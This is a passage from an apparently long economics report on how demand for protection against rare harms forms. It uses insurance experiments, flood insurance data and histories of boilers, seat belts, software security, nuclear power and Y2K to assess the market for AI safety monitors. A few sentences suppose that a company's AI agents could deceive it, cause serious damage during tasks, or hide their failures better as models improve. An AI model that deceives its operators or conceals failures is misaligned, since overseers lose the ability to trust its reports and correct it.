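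Averages can also hide disagreement between buyers. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for low-probability hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance against losing $4. At most probabilities, the average bid was close to the average loss. At 1 per cent, where the average loss is 4 cents, some people bid nothing and others bid far more than 4 cents. The same split appeared when the possible loss was $40, and it persisted through 50 rounds of experience.

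Experimenters disagree about how general this split is. Ganderton, Brookshire and colleagues (2000) did not find it in their experiments on unlikely, large losses. Their participants bought more insurance as the loss became more likely or larger and as the price fell, much as the purchase rule predicts. But *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports an experiment with large sums at stake that again found many people who would pay nothing and many who would pay surprisingly large amounts.

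A vendor's sales depend on how widely companies differ in what they think a tool is worth, as well as on the average. Suppose a tool costs $1 million and 1,000 companies each think it is worth $600,000. The vendor sells none. If instead 300 companies think it is worth $2 million and 700 think it is worthless, the average is still $600,000, but the vendor has 300 customers. A market could therefore start among worried companies while most still ignored the danger, though the other 700 would be left unprotected.

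### Why people may never look at the odds

Most of these experiments gave people the odds for free. In *Ignoring Disaster*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2001) offer the cost of finding out the odds as one reason why people go without insurance even on very favourable terms. The same reasoning applies to a retailer that would have to pay $20,000 for a thorough test of its agents. If its managers see a 2 per cent chance that the test would reveal a problem, and fixing that problem would gain the retailer $500,000, they value the test at $10,000 on average. They therefore don't commission it, and they never learn whether they need a monitor.

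People can also overlook a risk by considering it in small pieces. In *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) argued that motorists consider one trip at a time, and that the chance of death or injury on each trip may be too low to concern them. A company that thinks about its agents one task at a time would make the same mistake. If an agent does serious damage once in 100,000 tasks and the company runs 1,000 tasks a day, it should expect three or four such failures a year.

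### What a small price does to prevention

Bed nets and deworming drugs are more like safety tools than insurance is, because they prevent the harm. In *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?* (2010), the economists Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas randomly varied the price at which prenatal clinics in Kenya sold insecticide-treated bed nets to pregnant women. Uptake fell by 60 percentage points when the price rose from zero to 60 US cents, even though a subsidy still covered 90 per cent of the cost. Women who got a free net were no less likely to use it than women who paid, so the price did not just screen out those who would have left the net unused.

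In *The Illusion of Sustainability* (2007), Michael Kremer and Edward Miguel found much the same with deworming drugs in Kenyan schools. Charging families for the drugs cut take-up by 80 per cent, and health education did not change behaviour. Much of the benefit of deworming goes to other people, who are less likely to catch worms from a treated child.

Malaria and worms were familiar dangers in these places, so the results are evidence against the idea that sales follow once a harm is visible. The effect would not be the same size for companies, because poor households may lack the cash for something they want. But the trials do suggest caution about free pilots, since a company that happily uses a free monitor for three months may still refuse to pay for it.

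### After a flood

Kunreuther and Pauly (2015) ran a web experiment on hurricane insurance to test whether a loss changes people's behaviour when it gives them no new information. They told participants the chance and the cost of a hurricane, and that both would stay the same from one period to the next. About 63 per cent made choices consistent with expected utility theory, the standard account in which people weigh each outcome by its probability. But a sizeable number of uninsured people bought insurance after suffering a loss.

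The same thing happens with real floods. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher 2013) combined records of US federal flood insurance policies with the dates and places of large floods. Floods are a useful case because the federal government sets the premiums and doesn't raise them for a house that has flooded, so a change in sales is unlikely to reflect a change in price. Most communities also have decades of flood records, so one more flood should teach residents little.

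Gallagher found no trend in the number of flood insurance policies per person in the years before a flood. The number rose by 8 per cent in the year of the flood, and a year later it was 9 per cent above its earlier level. It then fell steadily, and after nine years he could no longer distinguish it from its level before the flood. The pattern repeated when the same community flooded again, and the effect was no stronger after costly floods than after less costly ones.

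Most attention has gone to how the increase fades, but the increase is also small. If 20 of every 100 households had insurance before a flood, a 9 per cent increase brings the number to about 22, leaving 78 uninsured even after their own town has flooded. However, the decline is slower than in the example of the vendor who needed 18 months. A firm that started work on the day of one of the floods Gallagher studied would have its product ready soon after demand peaked.

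Gallagher also looked at communities that had not flooded but shared a local television market with one that had. Their insurance take-up rose by 2.8 to 3.6 per cent over the first five years, about a third of the rise in flooded communities. Local stations in markets with a large flood carried more than three times as many stories about floods as stations elsewhere. Viewers far from the flood reacted as strongly as those nearby, and they reacted no more strongly when the flooded county had a very similar flood history to their own. So they seem to have responded to the coverage without considering how relevant it was to the risk to their own houses.

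Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke (2023), in *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households*, looked only at places where nobody has to buy flood insurance. They found that the take-up rate rose 7 per cent the year after a flood disaster, and that the increase was gone after five years. The effect was substantially larger if there had also been a flood the year before.

### Forgetting, or never having known

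Gallagher asked what kind of learning would produce this pattern. In the simplest model, residents estimate the yearly chance of a flood as

(floods observed + α) / (years observed + α + β)

where α and β express their initial opinion and how firmly they hold it. Leave the initial opinion aside, and suppose a town has had 5 floods in 50 years, so that residents put the chance at 10 per cent. After a flood the next year, the estimate is 6/51, or about 11.8 per cent. It needs ten quiet years to fall back below 10 per cent. People who used the whole record would therefore react mildly, and their reaction would fade slowly.

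Now suppose each year counts for only 80 per cent as much as the year after it. The long record then counts for only as much as five years at full weight. If a resident's estimate of the risk starts at 10 per cent, it rises to 28 per cent after a flood. Each quiet year then cuts it by a fifth, and after five it is back below 10 per cent. When Gallagher fitted models of both kinds to the insurance data, the one that used the whole record could not match both the size of the jump and the speed of the decline. Models in which people gave less weight to older floods fitted better.

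Insurance could decline this way even if nobody forgot the flood. About 5.5 per cent of a county's residents move in each year, and newcomers may know nothing of earlier floods. Gallagher showed that a model in which people learn only from the years they have lived in a place could also produce the spike and the decline. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Insurance fell back faster in growing communities, but places with high migration did not react more strongly to a flood. Staff turnover could have the same effect in a company. The manager who bought a monitor after an incident may leave, and a successor who has never seen such an incident may not think the monitor is worth its yearly bill.

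### Why the rise lasted outside New York's flood zone

In *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery*, Petkov and Ortega (2024) compared New York City's official flood zone, where the government puts the yearly chance of flooding at 1 per cent or more, with the strip of land within 250 metres of it. Before Hurricane Sandy hit in October 2012, neighbourhoods mostly inside the zone had roughly 76 flood insurance policies for every 100 houses, while those mostly in the strip had 26. Sandy flooded 87 per cent of houses in the zone and 32 per cent in the strip.

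Insurance coverage rose sharply in both areas in 2013. Inside the zone, the increase was gone by the fourth year after the storm. In the strip, coverage rose by about 17 policies per 100 houses and was still at roughly that level in 2021, when the data end.

Petkov and Ortega explain the difference by looking at which policies people bought. Flooded households in the zone had to keep flood insurance for three years if they took federal relief money. Special group policies tied to this aid made up between 50 and 70 per cent of the increase there. When the group policies ran out, staying insured meant switching to an ordinary policy at a substantially higher price, and most households let their cover lapse. The decline was largely due to the end of an obligation rather than fading fear, as Carolyn Kousky had argued in earlier work on hurricanes.

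Nobody in the strip had to buy flood insurance. Nearly all the new policies there were of a cheap kind, costing around $400 a year. The government sold these only for houses that were outside the zone and had flooded at most once before. Petkov and Ortega conclude that people who were flooded for the first time raised their estimate of the danger and kept it high. That is plausible, but price may also have mattered. Petkov and Ortega accept that residents of the zone could have become just as worried but found the ordinary policies too expensive.

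The relief rule can't explain all of Gallagher's results. The increase he found lasted well beyond three years and also appeared in places that had not flooded, where few people would have received aid. Choi and colleagues found that demand also faded where insurance was voluntary. Demand after a disaster seems to fade in most places, but it can last when the experience is new to the buyer and protection stays cheap.

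New York also had a warning a year before the storm, when Hurricane Irene approached in August 2011. Officials stopped public transport and evacuated hospitals, but Irene caused little flooding in the city. Petkov and Ortega estimate that a neighbourhood entirely inside the flood zone went from 644 policies in 2010 to 671 in 2011, an increase of 4 per cent. They describe this as almost no effect, though it is close to what Gallagher found in places where people saw a flood on television.

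Official information had little effect on buyers either. In the first half of 2013 the government released draft maps that put more than 20,000 additional buildings in the flood zone. Petkov and Ortega compared people who bought insurance in the three months before March 2013 with people who bought in the three months after, when most of the maps came out. The rise in insurance in the strip was no larger in the later group. They do not treat this result as conclusive, and the maps had not yet taken legal effect. In *Learning from experience* (2025), the published version of their study, they still argue that more detailed information about flood risk could increase coverage before a catastrophe.

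### Managers and experts

Recent disasters influence managers as well as homeowners. In *Do Managers Overreact to Salient Risks?* (2017), Olivier Dessaint and Adrien Matray studied companies near a hurricane's path but outside the disaster area. After the storm, managers held more cash and wrote more about hurricane risk in their reports to investors, although the actual risk to their companies had not changed. Both reactions faded with time, closely resembling those of Gallagher's television viewers. The study shows that managers' fears rise and fall with events, but because holding cash is easy to start and reverse, it is weaker evidence about whether those fears would lead them to install a new technology.

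Expertise gives limited protection against such errors. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, attribute many of them to the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Participants in one of their studies thought accidents killed as many Americans as diseases did, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. In another, people saw a diagram of everything that could stop a car from starting. Those whose copies left out half the causes judged them about as complete as the full version. Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience were nearly as bad at noticing the missing causes.

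Slovic and colleagues also describe a test in which two researchers asked seven internationally known engineers to predict how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges did. A head of security could similarly judge a list of AI risks complete even if it left out deception by the company's own agents, because no such case had come to mind.

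### What carries over to companies buying AI safety

An incident at one AI user will probably raise demand at others, but the flood evidence suggests that the increase will be smaller than at the company that was hit and will depend on news coverage as well as relevance. It also suggests that vendors should watch renewals. American homeowners decide each year whether to keep their flood insurance, and Gallagher notes that multi-year contracts or automatic renewal could keep coverage at its post-flood level. A safety vendor could do the same by signing three-year contracts soon after an incident.

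Large companies could buy protection more steadily than homeowners do, because they have staff whose job is to remember past incidents and their customers may require protection by contract. Such a requirement would work like the three-year rule for as long as it lasted. None of the studies above observed companies buying preventive technology, so we can only guess how much these differences steady demand.

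The lack of a loss history matters more. In a town with 50 years of flood records, a big jump in demand after one flood is hard to justify. A company that has just started using AI agents has almost no records, so a strong and lasting reaction to its first loss would be reasonable, as in the earlier example of the rational firm. The newly flooded households just outside New York's flood zone reacted in much the same way.

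Before that first loss, not knowing the odds could raise or lower demand. In the experiment in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, fewer people refused to pay anything for protection when the odds were vague than when they were exact, and those who would pay offered more. This suggests that some buyers might pay for protection against a latent harm when its odds are unknown, but not when they are given a precise, tiny probability. But a company that doesn't know the odds also has a reason to wait until it knows more.

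Finally, the danger from AI changes as models improve. Gallagher assumed that each community's chance of flooding stayed the same for 50 years, so ignoring old floods counts as a mistake. Ignoring an old AI incident may be sensible if the model that caused it is no longer in use, but it may also be a serious error, because a newer model that makes fewer clumsy mistakes could do more damage when it does fail, or hide the failure better. Quiet years would then be weaker evidence of safety, but buyers who judge by recent experience will still find them reassuring. Choi and colleagues found that a flood has a larger effect when it comes soon after another, which suggests that frequent small failures might sustain demand where a single large one would not, though perhaps only for protection against the kinds of failure that keep happening.

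## Safety markets that formed after accidents

Steam boilers are a good test of whether frequent failures sustain demand for safety, because they failed often and in public. The harm was visible for decades before most factory owners paid to prevent it. In the United States, a boiler exploded almost every four days during the 1850s, according to the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (HSB), which later made a business of preventing such explosions. By the company's account, factory owners assumed that a boiler would occasionally explode and kill a worker or two.

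Markets or institutions for safety also formed after accidents in the car industry, computing and nuclear power. All four histories give dates for when people knew of the danger, when someone had a remedy, and when the people who could use it finally paid for it.

### Steam boilers

British factories adopted high-pressure steam in the early nineteenth century, often with untrained people running it. Some attendants put bricks on the safety valves to raise the pressure. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* reports 209 recorded deaths in the 1840s, 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s, though better records and the spread of steam power account for part of the rise.

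The remedy was inspection by a competent engineer. William Fairbairn, who often gave expert evidence at inquests, proposed it in 1851 and spent 1854 seeking support from Manchester manufacturers. The organisers invited 635 steam users to join an inspection association, and 271 had enrolled by the time it opened in January 1855. Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler. From 1859 rival companies sold inspection together with insurance, and many customers bought a token policy of perhaps £100 just to get a cheap inspection.

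By 1870 these bodies inspected fewer than 20,000 of Britain's boilers, less than a fifth of the total even on the most generous estimate. Witnesses told Parliament that the customers were mostly careful firms whose boilers were already in good order. Many customers disliked stopping production for an inspection. When an inspector found a dangerous boiler, the insurer could only refuse to renew the policy.

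Owners had little reason to do more, because most of the loss fell on their workers. One boiler-maker told MPs that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". An injured worker who sued would lose if a fellow employee's negligence had caused the accident, and few workers could afford to sue.

The inspection companies also worked to prevent regulation. Fairbairn wanted his association to remove any pretext for government inspection, and in 1869 directors of one insurer went to London to lobby MPs against a bill for compulsory inspection. The bill failed. Two years later a parliamentary committee, whose chairman sat on the committee of the Manchester association, advised against compulsion. The law Parliament passed in 1882 only required reports of explosions and let officials investigate them. Bartrip concludes that private inspection almost certainly delayed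 regulation. If he is right, the early market protected its customers but made protection less likely for workers at other firms.

Deaths fell after about 1870, even though the number of boilers grew quickly. Bartrip suggests stronger steel, better construction, private inspection and better medical care as possible reasons, but he cannot tell from the records how much each contributed.

American steamboats got a proper inspection law sooner, but only after several disasters. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* traces state inspection laws back to Alabama's of 1826, which had little effect because a state could regulate only travel within its borders. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, follow what Congress did after each large explosion:

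- In 1824 the *Aetna* blew up in New York harbour and killed 13 people. A bill to look into banning high-pressure boilers died in the House.
- In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 near Memphis. The government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers explode, which its researchers did partly by blowing some up in a quarry.
- In April 1838 the *Moselle* killed 151 near Cincinnati. Congress passed the first federal safety law, but it gave inspectors no criteria and left them to live on $5 fees from the boat owners they inspected.

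Seven steamboat explosions killed more than 700 people in eight months, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. The act that followed created a federal inspection service. Its inspectors had to fill every boiler with water once a year and test it at one and a half times its working pressure.

Langlois and colleagues found that the 1838 law had no measurable effect on explosions per mile travelled, and that the 1852 law had a large one. In 1853 there were about 2.2 explosions for every billion miles that passengers and crew travelled, where the earlier trend predicted 9.5. In 1860 the rate was again 2.2, against a predicted 3.7. The predicted rate fell because boats had been getting safer since the 1820s, as builders and engineers improved their equipment and practice. These estimates are rough because they rest on one observation a year for 36 years, but the difference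 between the two laws' effects is hard to explain by chance. Both laws applied to the same owners, but only the 1852 law made them submit to a test they could fail.

The idea for HSB predates the explosion of the steamboat *Sultana*, which killed more than 1,800 people on the Mississippi in April 1865. The company opened the next year, but its future founders belonged to a Hartford discussion club that dated from 1857 and had already spent much time debating how to combine inspection with insurance. English firms had also been selling the combination for seven years by then. The disaster may still have helped the founders raise money or find customers.

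The insurance was a good product. Fitch wrote in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, prepared for the company's fiftieth anniversary, that about half of boiler insurance premiums were spent on inspection. An early customer with two boilers and $4,000 of cover paid about $40 a year. In 1915 inspectors found about 179,000 defects in boilers, about 22,000 of them dangerous.

Even so, sales grew slowly. The company had 2,500 boilers under its care in April 1869, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. It had no American competitor for 17 years, which suggests that nobody else saw much of a market. In 1880, 14 years after owners could first buy protection, 170 boilers exploded in the country and killed 259 people, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (March 1881).

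No state had a legal code for boilers in the nineteenth century, according to *Engineering History* by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). In March 1905, an old boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state then appointed a board to write boiler rules, and ASME's *140 Years and Counting* dates their publication to 1908. ASME published a national code in 1915, and 49 states later wrote parts of it into law. Around the same time, states made employers liable for more of their workers' injuries, and Fitch lists these laws among the reasons firms began to buy much larger insurance policies. Owners had already known that boilers could explode, but now they would have to pay for more of the loss.

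### Seat belts

Car crashes killed about 38,000 Americans in 1954 and injured 1.5 million. Doctors, pilots and safety engineers first campaigned for seat belts in cars in the mid-1930s, according to *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a study for the US Department of Transportation. Aircraft had already carried lap belts for decades. By 1955 the American Medical Association and the American College of Surgeons had both asked carmakers to provide belts, and one insurer took 10 per cent off the premium of any driver who fitted two.

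Many drivers thought that a seat belt would trap them in a burning or sinking car and that it was safer to be thrown clear in a crash. Researchers at Cornell University had found that people thrown from the car had more than twice the risk of serious injury. The first obstacle to selling belts was the belief that they were dangerous, because buyers will not pay for a safety device they think is dangerous, however likely an accident is.

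The carmaker Nash had fitted seat belts to 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that owners had used only 1,000 of them. Ford later tried with much more money. It compared 81 crashed cars with belts to 81 similar cars without them, and found that belts reduced injuries by about 60 per cent. For its 1956 models, it made stronger door latches and a safer steering wheel standard, offered belts as an option, and set aside a third of a $21.8 million advertising budget to promote safety. Ronan estimates that making belts standard would have cost Ford over $37 million, and most customers did not yet want them.

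Ford's safety campaign began in September 1955. Chevrolet, which was advertising speed and new styling, pulled ahead in December, and in late January Ford's top managers ordered their staff to play safety down. The industry concluded that safety doesn't sell, and The Henry Ford's museum note *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* still gives that account.

Ronan disputes the claim that Ford's safety campaign drove customers away. One in seven buyers of new Fords ordered seat belts, which cost about $30 for a front pair with fitting. That was far more buyers than Ford had expected. Ford's share of the American market rose from 27.6 per cent in 1955 to 28.4 per cent in 1956, a bad year for the whole industry. At the Chicago motor show, 31 per cent of people who said they would like to buy a Ford gave safety as their main reason. General Motors had said it would not offer belts, but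 began offering them within months. Mac's Motor City Garage, in *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, agrees that the campaign did not drive customers away, but thinks that most of them ignored it.

The market shares are enough to reject the claim that safety ruined Ford's year, but not to show that safety won it any customers, because Ford was also advertising style and power, and its share had been even higher in 1954. The belt orders are better evidence. One buyer in seven ordered belts, which points to a real market among a minority of drivers, much like the split in the insurance experiments between people who would pay well and people who would pay nothing. That minority could have supported a specialist belt-maker, but a carmaker competing for the other six buyers had a reason to go back to selling horsepower.

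General Motors believed that any mention of crashes made driving seem less fun and hurt every carmaker's sales. Ralph Nader, a lawyer and campaigner, later claimed that General Motors executives had pressed Ford to end its campaign. Ronan repeats the claim, but sales alone could explain Ford's decision.

Customers who did want a seat belt had trouble finding a good one. The number of manufacturers jumped from about eight to 125 when carmakers began to offer belts. Car belts had no agreed standard because the carmakers' association, under General Motors' influence, had opposed a project to write one. Consumers Union tested 39 brands early in 1956, and two-thirds failed. As with used cars, buyers couldn't judge the quality of a belt by looking at it in a shop.

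Volvo removed another obstacle in 1959, when it introduced a belt, designed by Nils Bohlin, that crosses both the chest and the hips and fastens with one hand. Volvo let other carmakers use the patent without charge, but American carmakers still had to pay for the parts and fit them. They did not generally put shoulder belts in front seats until a federal standard required them in cars built from January 1968.

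In *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, Nader accused carmakers of knowing how to make their cars safer and choosing not to. General Motors hired detectives to look into his private life, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise publicly to a Senate committee. That September, Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the federal government set safety standards for every new car. Some states had already begun to require seat belts, starting with Wisconsin in 1961, and a 1964 law required safety features in cars the federal government bought.

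Tens of thousands of people had died on the roads every year for decades before the law passed, and no single crash explains its timing. Most Americans had blamed bad driving. Nader's book and the scandal around it shifted the blame to the manufacturers, who could do something about the deaths. Ronan suggests that Ford's retreat in 1956 may have helped bring about the law, because it left little hope that carmakers would compete on safety. Robert McNamara, the Ford executive behind the campaign, had warned his colleagues that the government would act if the industry did not.

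Although the law required cars to have seat belts, fewer than one in six American drivers wore them in the early 1980s. Use rose sharply only after states began fining people for not wearing them, starting with New York in 1984.

### Computer security

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a *worm*, a program that spreads by itself between computers. A design mistake made it copy itself so often that infected machines slowed to a halt. By the usual estimate, it reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet then. One way it got in was through a *buffer overflow*, in which an attacker sends a program more data than it has room for, overwriting adjacent memory to take control. A 1972 report for the US Air Force had already described this kind of attack.

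Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency had paid Carnegie Mellon University to set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), which collected reports of security flaws and helped people respond to attacks. But the government was paying for a better response to attacks, and the software itself remained as weak as before. Companies kept selling programs with buffer overflows. In 1998 researchers published StackGuard, an addition to programmers' existing tools that blocked many attacks exploiting these flaws, but most commercial software companies ignored it for years.

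In July 2001, the Code Red worm used a buffer overflow in Microsoft's web server to infect about 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September. The research firm Gartner then advised companies hit by both worms to consider replacing Microsoft's web server with a rival product. In January 2002, Bill Gates wrote to all Microsoft staff that security should take priority over new features. The company stopped most work on Windows for about two months while it trained its programmers and searched the code for flaws, which it estimated cost roughly $100 million.

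Unlike the software makers of 1988, Microsoft had a single product that customers could identify as the cause of their losses, and those customers could switch to another supplier. Gartner said so publicly. Microsoft therefore stood to lose business when its customers were harmed, even without legal intervention.

Microsoft's customers were slower to change. In January 2003, the Slammer worm infected most vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes, using a flaw for which Microsoft had released a free patch six months earlier. Companies had not installed it, partly because patches take staff time and can break working systems. In 2004, Microsoft updated Windows XP to turn on its firewall, which blocks unwanted connections, by default, giving millions of people protection they had not decided to buy.

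People whose personal data was stolen often never heard about it. California made this harm visible with a law that took effect in July 2003 and required organisations to tell people when someone had taken their unencrypted data. State legislators had a personal interest in the issue because intruders had recently got into the state's payroll records, which included their own. When criminals obtained records from the data broker ChoicePoint, the company at first wrote only to the roughly 35,000 victims in California, since no other state required it. An outcry in early 2005 made it notify well over 100,000 people across the country. Other states copied California's law, and all fifty had one by 2018.

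States passed breach disclosure laws in different years, so researchers can compare states with and without one. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that the laws cut identity theft from data breaches by about 6 per cent. The effect is modest, and some of it may come from victims taking precautions after a warning letter rather than from companies spending more on security.

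Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, found that companies strengthened their risk management after attacks in which they lost customers' financial information. Other attacks had little effect on their share price or anything else. Ashraf (2022), in *The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance*, found that companies also improved their internal controls after breaches at similar firms. Neither study measures how much more these companies spent on security products, which a vendor would want to know.

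*Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (Romanosky, 2016) estimated that a typical incident cost the company under $200,000, about as much as it spent on computer security in a year. After such an incident, a company that counts only its own losses may reasonably decide that its security budget was about right, even if its customers lost far more.

### Nuclear power

The nuclear industry had a clear warning before its accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, shut off emergency cooling water that the reactor needed. The reactor was running at low power and was not seriously damaged. In February 1978 an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's supplier, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. He proposed new instructions for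 operators at all the company's plants. The instructions would have cost almost nothing, but his colleagues were still discussing them a year later.

On 28 March 1979 a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a Babcock & Wilcox reactor running at nearly full power. The operators cut back the cooling water, and about half of the core melted. Little radiation escaped, and later studies found no clear effect on nearby residents' health. The owner lost a nearly new reactor and faced a clean-up that cost around $1 billion. The accident therefore did visible harm to one company but was closer to another warning sign for the public.

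Other utilities had lost nothing yet from the Three Mile Island accident, but they expected to. If the public or the regulators lost confidence in nuclear power, every company that owned a plant could lose its investment because of another company's mistakes. In December 1979, less than nine months after the accident, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards for running plants and check whether members met them. The utilities paid for it, and every company with a nuclear plant joined.

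INPO sends teams of experienced staff, many from other utilities, to inspect and grade each plant roughly every two years. The chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the sociologist Joseph Rees's history of the institute, is named after the way its members saw their position. Because the grades were shared, a badly run plant could no longer save money at the others' expense without their knowing, and this is how INPO overcame the usual temptation to let rivals pay for safety.

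Peer pressure from INPO had far more influence once the federal regulator had shown that it would shut a plant down. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little result. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its case to the owner's board, and the company's leaders left soon afterwards.

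The utilities and the carmakers both thought that one company's conduct could damage the whole industry. The utilities inspected one another because they feared another accident, while the carmakers discouraged talk about crashes. They probably responded differently because of what the public already believed. After Three Mile Island, nobody could keep reactor accidents out of the news, but in 1956 most drivers still did not think that carmakers could make crashes less deadly.

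### How long it took

| Case | Danger on record | Remedy available | Last event before the response | Response | Years from danger to response | Years from last event to response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British factory boilers | 1840s | Inspection service, 1855 | Explosions of 1880–81 | Law on inquiries, 1882, with no duty to buy inspection | About 40 | 1 to 2 |
| US steamboats | 1824 | Research on causes of explosions, 1836 | Explosions of 1851–52 | Federal inspection, 1852 | 28 | Under 1 |
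| US factory boilers | 1850s | Inspection with insurance, 1866 | Brockton, 1905 | Massachusetts boiler rules, 1908 | About 55 | 3 |
| US seat belts | Mid-1930s | Lap belts tested in cars, 1955 | Nader's book, 1965 | Federal safety law, 1966 | About 30 | 1 |
| Microsoft's software | 1988 | StackGuard, 1998 | Code Red and Nimda, 2001 | Gates's order, 2002 | 13 | Under 1 |
| US nuclear plants | 1977 | Proposed new instructions, 1978 | Three Mile Island, 1979 | INPO, 1979 | 2 | Under 1 |

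Some of these dates are debatable. The danger of car crashes was arguably on record well before the 1930s, and software makers arguably should have known about buffer overflows from 1972. Using either earlier date would lengthen the delay.

Protection against the known dangers of boilers and cars took decades to become general, and people kept dying in the meantime. Voluntary buyers in those years accounted for fewer than one in five British boilers and one in seven new Fords. The rest of the market followed when a law required it or when liability increased the buyer's share of the loss. Microsoft and the nuclear utilities acted without a new law because the loss threatened their own business. Harm to other people was not enough by itself to prompt action in any of the six cases in the table.

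The last column looks much more encouraging for anyone who hopes to sell safety after an accident, but it has to be read with the remedy column, because in every row somebody had worked out at least part of the answer before the final event. Congress could require seat belts in 1966 because companies had been making them for years, and Massachusetts could write boiler rules in three years because insurers had been inspecting boilers for four decades. INPO comes closest to an exception, since the utilities built it from nothing in nine months, but it was an inspection body that they could staff with people who already knew how to run reactors. An AI safety tool that needed years of research would not arrive so quickly.

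The makers of those early remedies often did badly from them. HSB did well, but the Manchester association had to imitate its insured rivals to survive, Ford gave up after a few months, and Volvo earned nothing from other carmakers for its patent. The tools were ready when the law came, but developing them early was not necessarily profitable.

### Why these cases may mislead

All four cases are famous because the accidents eventually led to a response. Historians write about the worm that led to CERT and the accident that led to INPO, but much less about accidents that led to nothing. A fair sample would include those accidents, and would probably show longer delays and weaker responses. The British boiler case offers some evidence of this, since Parliament knew of more than 700 deaths in one decade but never made inspection compulsory in the period Bartrip covers.

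The same bias affects the choice of the last event. The explosions of 1851–52 look decisive because a strong law followed. Someone watching in 1824, 1830 or 1838 could have expected each disaster to be the turning point, and would have been wrong the first two times and partly wrong the third. A vendor who plans to start work after the decisive accident has the same problem, because nobody can tell at the time whether an accident will bring in customers.

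The effect of an accident is also hard to separate from the effect of the law that follows it. Steamboat owners in 1853 may have taken more care because inspectors could now fail their boilers, or because 700 people had just died. Langlois and colleagues tested other years for the change and found that 1852 fitted best, but a change at about that date is consistent with both explanations. The breach-notification laws give a cleaner comparison because states adopted them at different times, and the measured effect of those laws was small.

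AI differs from these industries in ways that could shorten or lengthen the delay. A few companies train the most advanced models, so they resemble the nuclear utilities, and news of a failure reaches everyone within hours. Thousands of companies use those models, and they are more like the owners of factory boilers. Boiler rules from 1915 remained useful for decades because boiler design changed slowly, but a rule for today's AI agents might be out of date before most companies had complied with it. These industries also survived their accidents and could still improve safety decades later, which might be impossible after the worst AI catastrophes.

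## Safety bought before the harm, and tools that waited for buyers

In the late 1990s, companies and governments spent about $200 billion fixing the Y2K bug before it had cost most of them anything. Owners of boilers and cars had put off far cheaper protection for decades while people died. Understanding why they acted differently could help a seller of AI safety products predict which latent harms people will pay to prevent.

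### The year 2000 fault

In the 1960s, programmers often stored a year as two digits to save memory, which cost around $1 a byte in one IBM machine, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. These programs could read the year 2000 as 1900, so a payroll system might refuse to pay someone, or a bank might charge a century of interest.

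Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999) reports that the United States spent $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by federal agencies. That was half of the world total announced on New Year's Day by John Koskinen, who led the US government's effort. Slate notes that other estimates of the world total reach $500 billion. American spending peaked at about $32 billion in 1998, according to a Commerce Department report that Nextgov summarised. Most of the American money came from companies. According to the Senate committee's figures, AT&T tripled its estimate of its repair bill to $900 million, and McDonald's raised its own from $8 million to $30 million.

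Every program still running on 1 January 2000 would have to handle the new date, and the company running it would bear most of the loss from a failure, through late invoices, wrong wages or a stopped factory. Companies could also find out in advance what would go wrong by setting a clock forward. When Chrysler tried this at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. The test cost very little and showed managers a failure in their own factory rather than an average across other companies' factories.

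The fixed date also made waiting pointless. In the earlier example, waiting a year for a study made sense because the firm lost only one year of protection out of ten. But a company whose repairs would take two years had to begin by early 1998 to finish by the start of 2000.

Even so, the Senate committee complained in 1999 that some key sectors showed "extreme reluctance" to disclose whether their systems were ready. Regulators put pressure on organizations that were behind. American bank regulators inspected banks' preparations and told the banks to finish testing critical systems by 30 June 1999. The Securities and Exchange Commission made listed companies tell investors about their readiness and repair costs, so auditors asked about it too. Large companies sent questionnaires to their suppliers. Because of these pressures, managers had to spend the money even if they privately thought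 the danger was exaggerated.

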